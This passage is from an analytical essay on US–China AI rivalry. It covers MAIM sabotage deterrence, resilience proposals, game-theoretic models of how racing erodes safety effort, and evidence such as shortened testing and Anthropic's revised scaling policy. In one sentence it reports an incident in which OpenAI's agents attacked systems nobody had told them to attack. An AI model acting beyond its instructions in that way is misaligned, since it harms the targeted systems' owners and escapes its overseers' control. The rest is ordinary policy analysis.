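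MAIM, though meant to keep the peace, therefore works only if leaders fear superintelligence enough to attack. Mueller stresses that their beliefs matter more than the facts, so an attack could still happen even if Fearon is right. This also gives anyone who wants MAIM to work a reason to make Chinese leaders more afraid.

### A reason to stop

Rehman and colleagues raise the further difficulty that a government loses its project whether it gives it up or a rival destroys it. Suppose that success is worth 100 and stopping is worth zero. If sabotage destroys only the project, racing is worthwhile whenever there is any chance of escaping sabotage. If a failed attempt also wastes money worth 10, racing is worthwhile when the chance of escape is above about 9%. If the attempt could start a war, making the loss from failure 100, the chance has to be above 50%.

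With these invented numbers, the threat of sabotage alone deters a rival only if sabotage is at least 91% likely to succeed. Otherwise, much of the deterrence has to come from the fear of a wider war. MIRI similarly distinguishes between denial, which persuades a rival that it will fail, and punishment, which persuades it that the harm would outweigh the benefits of success. Punishment is more dangerous because a government may have to carry it out. In MAIM's favour, MIRI adds that many leaders dislike risk and might refuse a gamble that looks good on average.

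Hendrycks and Khoja say MAIM can be useful even if it does not stop a determined rival. Tying threats to a recursion might push developers towards slower methods that keep people in charge. A government that went ahead with a recursion anyway would have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow it down and reveal its intentions.

A government also needs to believe that stopping will leave it better off. American leaders who gave up a project under threat would want to know that China was not continuing in secret and would not use the same threat to demand something else. Supporters of MAIM hope that the threat of sabotage will give both countries a reason to accept inspections, which could later support an agreement. On that view, MAIM is a temporary arrangement that succeeds if it lasts until a better one is in place.

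### How likely is MAIM?

Hendrycks and Schmidt wrote in TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* that they expected MAIM to become the default. Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, is less confident in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*. Delaney estimates a 70% chance that China will expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, a 60% chance that, if so, Chinese attacks will delay American AI by at least six months, and a 60% chance that, if they do, the United States will back down. The chance of all three happening is therefore about 25%.

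The same numbers also give the chances of the other outcomes if the United States races.

| Outcome | Chance |
|---|---|
| China does not expect to become powerless | 30% |
| China expects it, but causes no six-month delay | 28% |
| China causes the delay and the US carries on | 17% |
| China causes the delay and the US backs down | 25% |

By Delaney's own definitions, the last two rows both include a delay of at least six months, so the chance that this rivalry slows AI by that much is about 42%, not the 25% Delaney gives. In two of every five of those cases, the United States carries on after an effective Chinese attack, which is the path most likely to lead to war. The estimates are one analyst's judgement, and they don't include a separate figure for the case that would be MAIM's real success, in which the United States never races because it expects an attack.

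Delaney thinks whether MAIM is desirable depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how hard it is to make superintelligence safe, and how one feels about sharing the future with China. Someone who thinks safety is nearly hopeless without a long pause might accept some missile strikes to get one. Those who favour MAIM should leave data centres exposed, while those who would rather see the United States race should harden them and promise severe retaliation.

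### Mazarr's alternative

Mazarr would also harden the data centres, but without racing for dominance. He proposes that the two governments promise not to attack each other's AI projects and make themselves hard to hurt, an arrangement he calls Resilient Equilibrium. He expects superintelligence to arrive through "a thousand incremental steps", sooner in some fields than in others. People would still have to test discoveries and build factories, so neither country would face a single moment at which it had to attack or submit.

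Mazarr thinks the more likely danger is a series of smaller disasters, such as a terrorist's engineered virus, a cyberattack on a hospital system or an AI that causes harm unprompted. Destroying Chinese data centres would prevent few of these. Early in 2026 he thought the first might come within months. In September Amodei described an incident roughly like those Mazarr had in mind, in which OpenAI's agents attacked systems nobody had told them to attack.

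Under this plan, Washington would adopt a formal doctrine of not attacking China's AI projects, and Beijing would do the same. Each would disclose more about its military posture, avoid using new AI capabilities to bully the other, and cooperate against threats both fear, such as terrorists with biological weapons. Mazarr does not think promises are enough, because the two governments trust each other so little. Both would therefore spend more on intelligence to track each other's progress and identify who was behind an attack.

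Each would also have to keep up in AI, so that neither felt desperate. Mazarr writes mainly about the United States, which he thinks is unlikely to fall far behind. China, with about a seventh of the American compute, is in a much harder position. For the balance to reassure Beijing as well, Washington would have to accept China staying close behind, which is difficult to combine with controls meant to widen the gap.

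The largest task is resilience. Both governments would disperse and defend their data centres, keep spare capacity, protect power and water systems, and train people to manage without them. American companies own most of the data centres and much of the grid, so Washington would have to pay them or pass laws, while Beijing could often give orders to state firms. These measures aim to prevent either country from crippling the other's AI or escaping retaliation for an attack. Mueller warns that retaliation is a weak threat against sabotage that nobody can trace, so defences against such sabotage would have to suffice on their own.

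A government can start on resilience without waiting for its rival, which is an advantage over both MAIM and a treaty. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends resilience whether AI progress is fast or slow. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) argues that resilience could also help a country compete, because accidents, misuse and disruption reduce what a country gains from AI.

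Supporters of MAIM would see some of the same measures as a threat, because a government making a secret bid for superintelligence would want its data centres dispersed, hidden and well defended. Hiding them also conflicts with Mazarr's wish for each side to know what the other is doing. Governments could reduce the problem by dispersing data centres openly and relying on spare capacity, which a rival can count but cannot easily destroy.

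The choice between the two plans depends mostly on whether AI progress will be gradual. If it is, threatening to bomb data centres creates a danger of war for very little benefit. If fully automated AI research could open a huge gap between the countries within months, Mazarr's pledge would require the one that is behind to do nothing while it loses, and he concedes that a single decisive threshold could change leaders' calculations. The two governments could exempt such research from their promises, but they would then need a reliable way to detect it, as they would under MAIM.

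## Does rivalry reduce safety effort? What the models show

Even if the two governments never sabotage each other, their rivalry could make AI more dangerous by reducing safety effort. Safety effort is the money, staff, computing power and time that developers spend on making AI reliable, secure and controllable. A developer that wants to get ahead may feel that it cannot spare these resources. Economists and political scientists have used formal models to work out when rivalry would reduce safety effort. These models don't measure how much it has done so in practice.

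### How the prize decides the game

In an invented example, the United States and China each choose to develop AI carefully or fast. If only one is fast, it wins. If both make the same choice, each is equally likely to win. The risk of disaster is zero if both are careful, 20% if one is fast and 40% if both are, and a disaster leaves both with nothing. The table gives each country's average payoff under two beliefs about the prize. Under both beliefs, the winner and loser share 100 if there is no disaster, so each gets 50 on average when they make the same choice and avoid one.

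| Choices | Risk of disaster | Winner gets 100, loser 0 | Winner gets 60, loser 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 0% | 50 each | 50 each |
| US fast, China careful | 20% | US 80, China 0 | US 48, China 32 |
| US careful, China fast | 20% | US 0, China 80 | US 32, China 48 |
| Both fast | 40% | 30 each | 30 each |

With the larger prize, the United States does better by being fast whatever China does. It gets 80 instead of 50 if China is careful, and 30 instead of nothing if China is fast. China faces the same choice, so both are fast, and each expects 30 when it could have had 50. With the smaller prize, being careful is always better, by 50 to 48 if the other side is careful and by 32 to 30 if it is fast. The technology is equally dangerous in both columns, so the difference in behavior comes from the prize. Being fast becomes the better choice when the winner's share rises above 62.5,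 because an 80% chance of 62.5 is worth 50, which is what each side gets when both are careful.

Governments act on what they believe the prize to be. Suppose the true split is 60 to 40, as Chinese officials think, but American officials believe that the winner takes everything. The United States will be fast and China will be careful. The American payoff falls from 50 to 48 and the Chinese payoff from 50 to 32. One government's exaggerated view of the prize is enough to create a 20% risk of disaster, and the other country bears most of the loss. If Ó hÉigeartaigh is right that the race is largely an American idea, this is the case to worry about.

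### Capability minus safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models teams that can cut safety a little or a lot, as real developers can. Most later work builds on this model. Each team has some level of capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The probability that this AI works equals the winner's safety level. If it doesn't work, it causes a disaster for everyone.

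A team with a capability of 1.5 and a safety level of 0.9 scores 0.6. It loses to a team with a capability of 1.2 and a safety level of 0.5, which scores 0.7. The less able team wins by taking more risk, and the world faces a 50% chance of disaster.

How much risk the teams take depends partly on their enmity, *e*. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. At an enmity of 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, and at 0 it does not care who wins. Risk-taking also depends on *μ*, the highest capability a team can have. Each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and *μ*. The higher *μ* is, the more the outcome of the race depends on capability rather than on which team skips precautions.

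If every team knows every capability, the leader's safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by the enmity *e*, up to a maximum of 1. A leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3 at full enmity, which leaves a 70% risk of disaster. At an enmity of 0.5 it chooses 0.6, which leaves a 40% risk. If the leader chose a higher safety level, the second team would gain by cutting its own precautions and overtaking.

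Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that don't know any team's capability, including their own. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster.

| Teams | Enmity | *μ* | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own capability | Everyone knows every capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
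| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Lower enmity always reduces the risk or leaves it at zero. Adding teams usually raises the risk, except when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters far more than risk-taking. In that case, only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals.

Surprisingly, risk is lowest when teams do not know whether they are ahead or behind. Such a team cannot tell whether cutting corners would change the result, but it knows that doing so adds risk. In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers were close to this position, because nobody knew how hard the problem was. Laboratories now test their models constantly and publish scores, so the last two columns are more relevant. Knowing the rival's capability raises the risk in the first row and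 lowers it in the last.

### What a small lead is worth

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck, which changes the result about information. In their model, a race's decisiveness, *m*, measures how reliably a small lead turns into victory. If one state's score is 0.3 higher than the other's, its chance of winning is 57% when *m* is 1, 86% when it is 6 and 95% when it is 10.

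States are more tempted to cut safety when a little extra performance is likely to settle the race, so more decisive races are usually more dangerous. Decisiveness also determines whether knowing the rival's capability makes the race safer. If two states learn they are far apart, both have less reason to cut safety, but if they learn they are close, they may cut it drastically. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main example, the first effect is stronger when decisiveness (*m*) is below 6, so public knowledge of capabilities makes the race safer. Above 6, the second effect is stronger, and the race is safer if each state knows only its own capability.

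They illustrate the point with the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons. Nobody could say how much extra effort would achieve, and physicists in rival countries went on publishing important results. By 1942 the United States could forecast fairly accurately when it would have a bomb, and its spending on the project rose sharply. Three years later it went ahead with the first test, although the physicist Edward Teller and some colleagues still worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. But the country had entered the war against Germany and Japan in December 1941, so greater certainty about the bomb was only one reason to hurry.

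Other cases show that information about a rival's progress can either slow a race or speed it up. Accurate public figures on Soviet missiles might have slowed the American build-up during the missile gap. But the Americans sped up after Sputnik showed that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead in space. Emery-Xu and colleagues give one case for each combination of gap (large or small) and information (public or private), which is enough to illustrate the theory but not to test it.

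The effect of publishing precise estimates of how close China is to the US in AI depends on how much a lead is worth, which is disputed. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of a few months could be decisive. If the US and Chinese governments agree with him, the estimates could encourage both to reduce their safety efforts. If such a lead brings only a modest advantage, the estimates are more likely to calm them.

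The model also covers a race in which both the winner's and the loser's experiments are dangerous, which seems realistic for AI. Some of the benefit of each state's precautions then goes to a rival that might win, so both take fewer precautions. If one state is more tolerant of disaster, its opponent also becomes less careful. Emery-Xu and colleagues assume that autocracies are more tolerant of disaster than democracies, and conclude that a democracy would choose less safety against an autocracy than against another democracy.

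### The rival close behind

In both of these models, each state decides once. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) lets two states wait and learn. In each period, a state can deploy the most powerful version of a technology that it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or hold off. Both states gradually learn more, so the one behind may catch up. A disaster is worse for each state than losing, but losing becomes worse as enmity rises.

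The option to wait changes which state is most dangerous. The state that is behind waits if it has little chance of winning even by taking risks, or if it does not much mind losing. But if enmity is high and its existing technology might be good enough to win, it takes the risk before it understands what it has built. Once it catches up, it can get the same performance more safely, so it becomes more careful. A tie is therefore safer than a small gap when enmity is high and the laggard is capable, although Hatz summarises this model as a warning about closely matched rivals.

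China is a few months behind in models and much further behind in compute. If its leaders feared American dominance enough to gamble, they would be in the dangerous position under the model. The risk would fall if China caught up, or if it fell so far behind that it stopped trying. Stafford and colleagues warn against taking this as advice to widen or narrow the gap, and think reducing enmity may work better. If Chinese leaders do not think superintelligence is worth a gamble, a modest gap is not especially dangerous.

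Some experimental evidence suggests that losing makes people reckless. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Falling behind made them more likely to choose the unsafe option. They were also much more likely to choose it just after a rival had. A higher private risk seemed to make them more careful, but the estimates are too imprecise to be sure. Players in an experiment risk far less than governments do, so this is weak evidence about how a state would behave.

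Stafford and colleagues also find that safety research can backfire. In one of their examples, with fairly low enmity, both states deploy their most powerful version at every stage if each deployment has less than about a 17% chance of causing a disaster. Above 17% the state behind holds off, and above 20% the leader does too. Research that cut the risk from 21% to 16% would therefore make an eventual disaster more likely, because both states would start deploying technology they had held back. Once both are willing to deploy it anyway, any further improvement in safety helps, which is also why safety research is more likely to help when enmity is high.

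### Whether fear of disaster is enough

Fear of a disaster that would hurt both countries might restrain them. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), gives a condition for this. Let *A* be the value of reaching AGI first and *B* the value of coming second. If only one country accelerates, the other still has a chance *x* of being first. Both suffer a loss *c* if either accelerates.

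A country that accelerates alone gains (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). If this is more than the shared cost *c*, both countries accelerate even though both would be better off holding back, which is the prisoner's dilemma of the title. With *A* at 100, *B* at 0 and *x* at 0.2, the gain is 30, so *c* has to exceed 30 before restraint becomes possible. If the prizes are 60 and 40, the gain is only 6. As in the invented game, the incentive to accelerate depends on the difference between winning and losing, not on the total value of AI.

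Even a very large *c* does not guarantee restraint here. If one country accelerates, it creates the whole danger, so the other cannot reduce that danger by holding back and might as well accelerate too. Each will hold back only if it expects the other to do the same. In the invented game, by contrast, a second fast country adds another 20 percentage points of risk, so holding back still does some good. Restraint therefore depends heavily on whether one careful country makes the world safer when the other is reckless.

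*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a bleaker result, that the size of the shared disaster cancels out of the two sides' calculations and so does not deter them. The winner-takes-all column above shows how something like this can happen. A country whose rival is fast gets nothing by being careful, so it will be fast too, even if the risk of disaster is 99%. This holds only if losing is as bad as a disaster. If the loser gets 40 instead, a high enough risk makes being careful the better choice.

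Fudenberg and Koh (2026) are more hopeful in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. In their model, two firms continually choose how fast to develop AI, while the maximum safe level of capability rises at a steady rate. When the leading firm exceeds that level, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. Both race if this risk is low, but if it is high, the leader pauses at some point to protect its own future profits. At intermediate levels of risk, either pattern can persist, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

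In the restrained pattern, the trailing firm keeps racing until it catches up, while the leader waits for it or for safety research. Applied to countries, restraint would require the United States to give up its lead. People who want a lead so they can use it to work on safety might accept that, but those who think second place is intolerable would not.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, faster progress in safety makes restraint more likely. It raises the speed at which firms can advance without any risk, so they give up less by holding back. Stafford and colleagues, by contrast, found that safer technology could encourage recklessness. In their example, safety research makes a dangerous technology somewhat less dangerous but still not safe. Safety research may therefore backfire when it only partly solves a problem.

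Repeated choices can also make restraint easier. In a second version of the model by Abraham and colleagues, AGI may arrive in any round, and until then both countries earn ordinary returns from AI. Suppose accelerating alone would leave a country 10 units better off than holding back if AGI arrived that round. If the chance of AGI each round is 10%, holding back is still better as long as it earns about 1.1 units more per round in ordinary returns. If the chance is 50%, it has to earn 10 more. Restraint is therefore easier when AGI looks distant, but only if careful development earns more in the meantime, which is doubtful if faster developers have better products to sell.

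Root finds instead that repetition, the prospect of a new "wonder weapon" and the chance to strike first all make the rivalry worse. The results may differ because countries in Root's model can sabotage each other, while those in the other RAND model can only speed up. In the last version of Root's model, the risks of misuse, loss of control and the spread of dangerous AI build up over time, which could give both countries a reason to cooperate.

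### Seeing whether a rival speeds up

Fudenberg and Koh also disagree with Armstrong and colleagues about the effect of information. They find that restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities for a while before deploying them. Suppose both firms develop at half the maximum speed, and each can see the other's progress only after six months. A firm that secretly goes at full speed gains a lead equal to three months of full-speed progress before its rival notices. With a delay of one month, it gains about two weeks.

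*Racing to Ruin* (2026) finds a similar problem when the risk of disaster is high and each firm would stop if the other did. If the firms cannot properly observe whether their rival has stopped, they enter a war of attrition, in which each keeps going in the hope that the other will give up first. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) applies the idea to two countries and finds that a pact lasts only while each still has time to respond to a secret advance by the other.

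These results can be reconciled with the earlier ones. Learning about a rival can only change how hard states race if they choose once, but if they choose repeatedly, they can also make their restraint depend on the rival's, which requires seeing what it does. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that information may play this different role where agreements are possible. So knowing exactly how close a rival is can be harmful, even though knowing whether it has sped up can be very useful. In practice it is hard to get one kind of information without the other, since an inspector who checks for a secret training run will probably learn how good the model is.

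Sharing discoveries, by contrast, changes who is ahead. In *The IAEA Solution*, the leading state shares some of its technical discoveries, and in return the trailing state agrees not to pursue one kind of technology. Under some conditions, both states have an interest in keeping this bargain even if no one enforces it.

### Companies inside the two states

Most of these models treat a country as one decision-maker. Abraham and colleagues, for example, assume that governments guide the choice between speed and caution. But laboratories within each country also compete with one another, so a government that preferred caution would have to impose it on companies that might prefer speed.

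*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three such companies deciding how much of their compute to spend on making AI more capable during the period when AI takes over its own research. If they race, they get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that is best for all three together, they take 69 months, and the chance falls to about 4%. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from an existing scenario, so these figures illustrate how the model works and are not forecasts.

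The laboratories race because each wants the prize for being first and ignores the danger that its speed creates for the others. Removing only the desire for the prize closes more than 90% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule, or 69% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%. The share is smaller if Gan removes the disregard for others first, but in every case the prize matters a great deal, as it does between states.

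Gan's model also separates speed from spending on safety. If every laboratory raised the share of its compute that goes to safety from 5% to 25% but kept racing, the chance of catastrophe would fall only from 75% to 54%. Slowing down would reduce it much more. This result partly reflects Gan's assumption that half of ordinary safety learning needs time but no compute. If safety depends more on large experiments, extra spending would help more and extra time would help less. Still, the result suggests that a company can become more dangerous by moving faster even if it maintains its safety budget. In September 2026 six American AI and chip companies signed a White House accord that provides for safety audits but does not limit speed, and Gan's model predicts that the accord will not slow them.

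Each laboratory races harder when there are more of them, and restraint by one achieves much less than a rule for all. An American rule could cover every American laboratory but no Chinese one. Gan also finds that laboratories would slow to the common pace if they all published their findings at once, because none could then get ahead. In practice, laboratories publish more slowly and less completely, and Chinese companies that release a model's weights do not necessarily explain how they made the model.

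### Safety work that pays, and accidents that teach

Armstrong and colleagues subtract every unit of safety from a team's score. But some safety work also improves the product. An AI system that follows instructions reliably is safer and easier to sell, and a company that protects its models from thieves also protects its lead. If better performance made up for half of the score a team lost to safety, the effect in their model would be the same as doubling *μ*. With two teams, full enmity and a *μ* of 1, the chance of disaster would fall from 67% to 42% if capabilities were public, and to 33% if each team knew only its own.

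The effect is smaller for work that customers never notice. Months of testing for rare but dangerous behaviour may do nothing for a company except delay a release, so a company under pressure would probably cut this testing first. Rivalry could therefore increase total spending on safety while reducing the part that guards against catastrophe, a result that cannot appear in a model that represents safety as a single number.

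The models also mostly leave out small accidents. A disaster usually ends the game, so nobody learns from it. Abraham and colleagues suggest that minor accidents might provoke a public backlash and make a hasty developer lose its advantage. Suppose that in the invented game, a country that goes fast while its rival is careful has a 30% chance of such a setback, which leaves the two countries level. Going fast would then be worthwhile only if the winner's share were above about 68, instead of 62.5.

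Accidents can also teach developers what to fix, but a rival can't learn from accidents it doesn't hear about. When anthrax escaped from a Soviet weapons laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed dozens of people, Soviet officials blamed tainted meat.

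## Does rivalry reduce safety effort? What the record shows

Formal models predict that companies and governments will take fewer precautions when a rival is close and the prize is large. Checking this against real conduct requires measuring safety effort and working out what caused any change in it. An American company that cuts its testing may be worried about DeepSeek, another American company, or its own shareholders.

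### What can be counted

Money and compute would be the best measures of safety effort, but companies seldom publish how they divide them. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the compute it had secured so far, spread over four years, to a new team working on how to control superintelligence. It dissolved the team in May 2024, and people familiar with the team's work told Fortune that the company had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for compute. Even if OpenAI had kept its promise, the promised amount would have become a smaller share of its compute as the total grew. If the total grew tenfold, for example, that share would fall from 20% to 2%.

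Staff numbers have a similar weakness. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees from the teams that make its models more capable to alignment projects. This was a real transfer of effort, but we can't tell from the number what share of Anthropic's staff works on safety, or whether that share had been shrinking as the company grew.

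Research papers are one public measure of safety effort. Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory found about 30,000 papers on AI safety from 2017 to 2022, roughly 2% of all AI research (*The state of global AI safety research*, 2024). About 40% had an American author and 12% had a Chinese author. The count excludes companies' unpublished research and gives minor and major papers equal weight. Safety's share can also fall while the effort grows. If safety papers double and all other AI papers triple, the share drops from 2% to about 1.3%.

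Promises are another possible measure of safety effort. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed safety commitments much like those Western companies had made earlier that year. But signing takes little effort, and outsiders can rarely check whether a company keeps its commitments.

The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns for limits on AI, grades companies on dozens of indicators. In its December 2025 index, Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and Meta and xAI a D. Among Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Zhipu got a D and Alibaba a D−. The grades depend heavily on what companies disclose, so a company that tests carefully but publishes little will do badly.

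Anthropic and xAI face the same Chinese competitors and the same American government, yet they have received very different safety grades. Rivalry with China might lower safety effort at every American company, but it cannot easily explain why some make so much less effort than others.

### Shorter testing

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to test its newest models for dangerous abilities, compared with six months for GPT-4, released two years earlier. OpenAI replied that automation had made testing more efficient, in which case fewer days need not mean less testing. But one person who had tested GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous abilities had emerged only after two months of testing, and a shorter test may miss such problems.

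People familiar with the matter blamed competition for the hurry. The newspaper listed Meta, Google and xAI as the competitors, all American.

There is better evidence that a Chinese company hurried OpenAI a few months earlier. When DeepSeek's R1 model drew worldwide attention in January 2025, Sam Altman welcomed the new competitor and said that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". This was a rare public statement that a Chinese rival had changed an American company's schedule. It does not establish that OpenAI cut its testing, because a company can also release a product early by leaving out features or assigning more engineers.

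The pressure also had little to do with national security. DeepSeek had a good, cheap product that OpenAI's customers could use instead. American investors were also alarmed, and Nvidia lost 17% of its market value in a day. Some of the pressure that starts in China may therefore reach an American company through its investors.

### The promise that Anthropic withdrew

The best-documented retreat on safety is Anthropic's. In September 2023 it published a policy that set capability thresholds, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon. It promised to pause development and deployment if a model was about to cross a threshold and the right safeguards were not ready. On 24 February 2026 it replaced this policy with one that contains no such general promise.

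Anthropic (2026) explained that the thresholds had been hard to apply. Its models now passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing them did not show that the risk was high, and more powerful models had appeared by the time slower laboratory studies were finished. Anthropic also complained of an "anti-regulatory political climate" and said that one company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone, citing a RAND report that called the highest standard of protection against theft "currently not possible".

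Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. One executive told TIME, in a remark Semafor repeated, that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Anthropic did not say which competitors it meant. Its announcement does not mention China, and it names OpenAI and Google DeepMind only as companies that had adopted similar policies. The new policy's introduction and its appendix on competitors name no rival company or country. Anthropic gave up the promise because it expected competitive pressure later, and it wrote that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen".

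China may have contributed indirectly. American politicians often cite China when they oppose regulation, and a pause would have hurt Anthropic less if federal rules had bound every American developer. This explanation is plausible, but Anthropic did not state it explicitly.

The new policy still promises delay in some situations involving "highly capable" models, which could automate or greatly speed up the work of top research teams in fields such as weapons or AI itself.

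| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
| All competitors at this level clearly have strong safety measures | Delay until its own measures are at least as good |
| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at no greater cost | A significant effort to match it, but not necessarily a delay |
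| A competitor is close and has weak safety measures | No promise to delay |

The last row is not in the policy but covers the situation left over once the others are excluded. A promise would be most useful there. A company with a long lead can wait, and one whose rivals are all careful has little to fear from being careful too. In the formal models, the temptation to cut corners is strongest when a reckless rival is close.

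Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, point out that the change did not lower any protection Anthropic already had in place. The old promise also had an exception, which at first covered only an extreme emergency. From the second version onwards, Anthropic could relax its safeguards if a competitor was about to cross a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund already doubted that the company would pause. They add that the old policy had given Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since admitting it would trigger expensive measures.

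There were still real losses. Anthropic had planned to protect its models against theft by hostile states once the models became more capable. It now only recommends this to the industry as a whole. Fear of China should encourage this kind of safety work, but it is expensive and customers do not notice it, so competition at home gives a company a reason to postpone it.

In return, Anthropic promised to publish an assessment of its models' risks every three to six months, along with a list of safety goals on which it will grade itself. These commitments may also change. The July edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four further revisions since February. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use Anthropic's example to weaken their own promises without offering anything in exchange. Since April 2025, OpenAI's policy has similarly allowed it to adjust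 its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

### China as an argument against rules

American officials have been more willing than Anthropic to bring up China. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". In the same speech, which Abiri quotes, he described how authoritarian governments had stolen AI and used it for surveillance and propaganda. A month later, OpenAI told the White House that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030". In *The AI arms race is putting safety last*, published by Pearls and Irritations, the economist Kenneth Rogoff says that American technology companies' main argument against regulation is the fear of losing ground to China.

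Warnings about losing to China have not always prevented AI regulation. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, which supporters said the United States needed to avoid losing to China, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. California and New York have since passed laws that require frontier developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. Counting the bills that passed or failed also misses rules that legislators may never have proposed because they expected to be accused of helping China.

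The Trump administration has itself restricted American companies' models. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Anthropic had suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls. Officials also made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and offer it in restricted tiers, after deciding that its capabilities were similar to those that had led them to restrict Anthropic's models. A government that cared only about speed would not have done this. But export controls exist to keep technology away from foreign rivals, so concern about rivalry may have led to more caution about who could use a model. That concern need not lead to more caution about whether a company can control the model, which is a different kind of safety effort.

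Voters do not seem to share the officials' priorities. In a Gallup survey published in September 2025, 80% of Americans preferred to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if this slowed development, while 9% preferred the fastest possible development with fewer rules. The question did not mention China, so the survey does not show how much of this support would remain if respondents heard the officials' argument about China.

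A survey experiment could test that. Half the respondents, chosen at random, would get the question as it stands, and the other half would also be told that slower development might let China move ahead. Any difference beyond chance would be the effect of mentioning China. With 1,000 people in each group and support near 80%, chance alone could produce a difference of about 3.5 percentage points, so the experiment would detect a large effect but could miss a small one. A third version that mentioned an unnamed competitor would help separate fear of China from a general dislike of losing.

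### Developers that held back

Anthropic's six-week training delay and its 14-day wait before using new models in research are the best evidence against the idea that rivalry always overrides safety. Dario Amodei's explanation of the delay, reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), was that Anthropic wanted better alignment and better protection against theft before training began. He said no incident had prompted the decision.

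Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead over an American competitor, but between an eighth and a quarter of the lead over Chinese models. By Amodei's figures, Anthropic risked much more against its American competitors than against Chinese ones.

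Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimate that Anthropic's six-week delay of one training run postpones dangerous AI capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though they think their model slightly underestimates the effect. Most progress continued because Anthropic did not stop its research. The delay matters more as safety effort than as a slowdown, because it gave Anthropic's security staff six more weeks to prepare before the new model existed.

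Anthropic calls the 14-day wait an experiment. Lifland expects that if the company kept to it throughout the period when AI takes over AI research, it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the offer hopelessly inadequate and compares it to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 while driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog.

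Anthropic will commit to 14 days on its own, while Amodei proposes 60 to 90 for every company. The gap gives a rough idea of the effect of competition, though a company might start with a short trial even if it had no competitors.

Investors did not seem to mind the delay. Parekh relays a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading after the announcement. If investors had expected the company to lose its position because of the delay, the price should have fallen. But one morning's trading is weak evidence, because the shares had dropped below their initial price the week before and the same essay also proposed legislation.

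Some critics suspect that a reputation for caution helps Anthropic raise money. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that Anthropic's earlier appeal for a slowdown, in June, came days after it had reportedly filed to sell shares at a valuation of nearly $1 trillion. Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) describes the industry as racing for market share and investors' cash, and points out that Anthropic was winning. A leading company has more to gain from a rule that slows everyone than a trailing company does. This suggests that a trailing company might not call for a slowdown, though it doesn't make Anthropic's safety work less real.

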